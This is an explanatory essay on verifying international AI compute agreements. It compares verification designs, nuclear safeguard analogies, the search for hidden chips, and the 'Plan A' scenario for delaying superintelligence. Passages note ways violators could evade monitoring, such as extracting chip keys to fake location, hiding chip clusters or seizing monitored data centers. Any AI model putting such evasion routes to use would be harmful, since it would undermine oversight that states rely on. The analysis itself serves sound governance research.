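In mid-2025, three research groups published detailed designs for checking compliance with AI agreements. Baker and colleagues divide the job into four questions: whether the declared models and outputs came from the declared work, whether they meet the agreed rules, whether the declared work accounts for all the computing at known data centers, and whether there are hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

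They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could, if fully developed, verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | The fullest view of what chips do | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
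| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | Checking the readings probably requires separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Little new technology | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | States already use them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States can act without consent | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

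The case for having six layers depends on how separate their weaknesses are. Suppose each layer misses 30 percent of violations. If the misses are independent, all six layers together would miss:

0.3^6 ≈ 0.07 percent

If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that rely on people, the combined miss rate rises to 0.3², or 9 percent. Some shared failure seems likely, because a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews, and meters and taps can monitor only the sites where someone has installed them.

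The other two designs come from Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and from Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten cataloged the measures in these designs and five other proposals. All three designs include on-site inspectors, cameras, short-notice inspections, chip tracking, satellite images and protection for whistleblowers. They differ on other measures:

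| Measure | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running declared work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reports on how owners use their computing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inspections of chip factories | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring power use to find hidden sites | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on data connections | No | Yes | Yes |
| Official approval before training | No | Yes | No |
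| Switches that disable chips | No | No | Yes |

Scher and Thiergart's list is the longest partly because they set out to collect as many methods as they could. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about tools that also let someone stop another country's AI work. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that power. A state that fears sabotage would probably insist on a similar safeguard.

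### From nuclear practices to data centers

Each familiar nuclear practice has a proposed AI counterpart, but none of the counterparts is working internationally.

| Nuclear practice | AI counterpart | What it needs | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial declaration of material and sites | A list of every large data center and its chips | A trusted body that can demand the list and keep it secret | No, only company statements and outside estimates |
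| Material accounting | Tracking chips from the factory, and matching declared work to available chip time | Cooperation from chipmakers, trusted meters and better models of power use | Partly, since chips have serial numbers but no complete registry exists |
| Challenge inspection | A short-notice visit to a suspected data center | A legal right to enter and some idea of where to look | No agreement grants the right, but a visit needs little new technology |
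| Seals and cameras | Tamper-proof server cases, cameras and secure activity logs | Hardware that rival states can both examine and trust | Ordinary cameras and seals exist, but secure cases and logs need more work |

Seals would be less informative in a data center than at a nuclear storage site. If a seal on a container of plutonium is intact, inspectors can conclude that nobody has removed the plutonium. An intact seal on a server shows that the chips are still inside, but they could have been training a forbidden model the whole time. The comparison works better for chips that have been switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors power down any hardware they cannot verify, then check continuously that it stays off.

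Challenge inspections have a similar limitation, because inspectors cannot take the equivalent of an environmental sample from a chip. An AI agreement would therefore work better if having undeclared chips were itself a violation, since inspectors would then only need to find them.

Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would answer signed messages from trusted computers, showing roughly where the chips are without a visit. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

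### New chips, known sites and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that anyone with enough computing to break an agreement must be under its controls. An agreement must therefore bring new chips into monitored sites, prevent violations at those sites, and find the chips that already exist elsewhere. For each of these three requirements, they ask whether enforcement would still work if an agreement had to lower its limit on computing.

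They expect the controls on new chips and known sites to work fairly well. New chips come from a narrow supply chain, and at a known site inspectors could monitor each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power to all of them.

The search for hidden chips would fail first, because satellite detection is already unreliable for facilities that use less than about 10 MW. But if an agreement controlled all new chips, inspectors would need to search only once, when the agreement began. Any chips they missed would gradually fail and fall behind newer ones.

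The table gives a rough estimate of how thorough that search would have to be. The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the table assumes that a violator can link all the hidden chips and use them for 30 days.

| Limit on one training run | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days | Share of the world's chips that inspectors would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 960,000 | 95 percent |
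| 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 | 99.5 percent |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,600 | 99.95 percent |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 960 | 99.995 percent |

A violator willing to wait longer would need fewer chips, so the real requirement could be even stricter. At the lowest limit, inspectors would have to find all but one chip in about 20,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility but not politics, which makes the controls on known sites look safer than they would be in practice. They treat shutting down a site as a reliable last resort, but a government could refuse, as Iran has refused access to known facilities. They also do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

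Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals, which pay more attention to monitoring known sites than to finding hidden ones. They do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on finding hidden sites, because progress there may be harder to achieve.

### Locating 98.5 percent of chips

*AI 2040*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. To deal with hidden chips, both countries would control the supply of new chips, find existing ones and move them to data centers that the other side could audit.

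The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarizes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the group expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide easily, and inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. He thinks the monitoring technology for the audited sites would take one or two years to prepare.

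At the end of 2025, the other 1.5 percent would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. Even if the estimate is right, a hidden project could therefore break a ban on training runs of that size. Plan A allows for the possibility that a hidden project may exist and is designed to keep it too far behind to matter. Alexander says the group calculates that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

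The group's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out the plan competently. It gives an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the share of the world's AI computing that China could acquire without leaving unambiguous evidence. Alexander's 1.5 percent is therefore close to a worst case, although the interval leaves some chance of a larger share.

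One branch of the scenario gives a hidden project about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a time when the world has around 200 million. About half of the world's total is doing AI research, so open research has 200 times as much computing as the hidden project. How much this slows the project depends on how strongly research speed responds to computing. The following simple formula is an illustration and not the group's own model:

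years to match one year of open research = 200^s

If research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the exponent s, a hidden project would need 200 years when s is 1, 14 years when s is 0.5, and under 4 years when s is 0.25. The claim that a hidden project would need more than a decade therefore depends on computing being very important to research, as well as on finding the chips.

The group acknowledges substantial uncertainty. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they have asked other researchers to improve the analysis. They also think hidden projects would be much more dangerous if the agreement began after AI had started to accelerate its own development.

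Past smuggling is another reason for doubt. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China is more than twice the 300,000 that the plan would have left unlocated at the end of 2025. The 98.5 percent figure could still be right, because the smuggled chips may be in ordinary Chinese data centers, and China could declare them. But sales records would be a poor guide to where those chips are. For chips made and sold inside China, American inspectors would have to rely largely on Chinese records.

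### Objections to Plan A

Some critics worry more about algorithms than about missing chips. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, in which case locating 98.5 percent of chips would offer little protection. The commenter wanted legal restrictions on sharing such research. The scenario's side replied that such restrictions could hurt public understanding of AI's risks, but that stricter rules might be worth considering if governments were willing to adopt them.

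Another commenter pointed out that if publication were restricted while American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about the efficient method and each could use it secretly. Plan A would instead make research public, slow the development of new algorithms and let computing capacity grow. Its defenders argue that a hidden project can copy published algorithms but not chips.

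Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects to the result of that choice. Under Plan A, companies and countries would build enormous computing capacity while agreeing not to use the most dangerous algorithms. A country that broke the agreement could start using those algorithms almost immediately. Forethought warns that a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week.

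If that is right, finding every chip would not be enough, because a government could seize a monitored data center and use the chips inside. An AI agreement with a warning time of a week would need nearly continuous monitoring instead of monthly checks like the IAEA's, and the other parties would have to decide in advance how to respond. Limiting the chip supply, which some participants in the discussion preferred, would leave fewer chips to seize.
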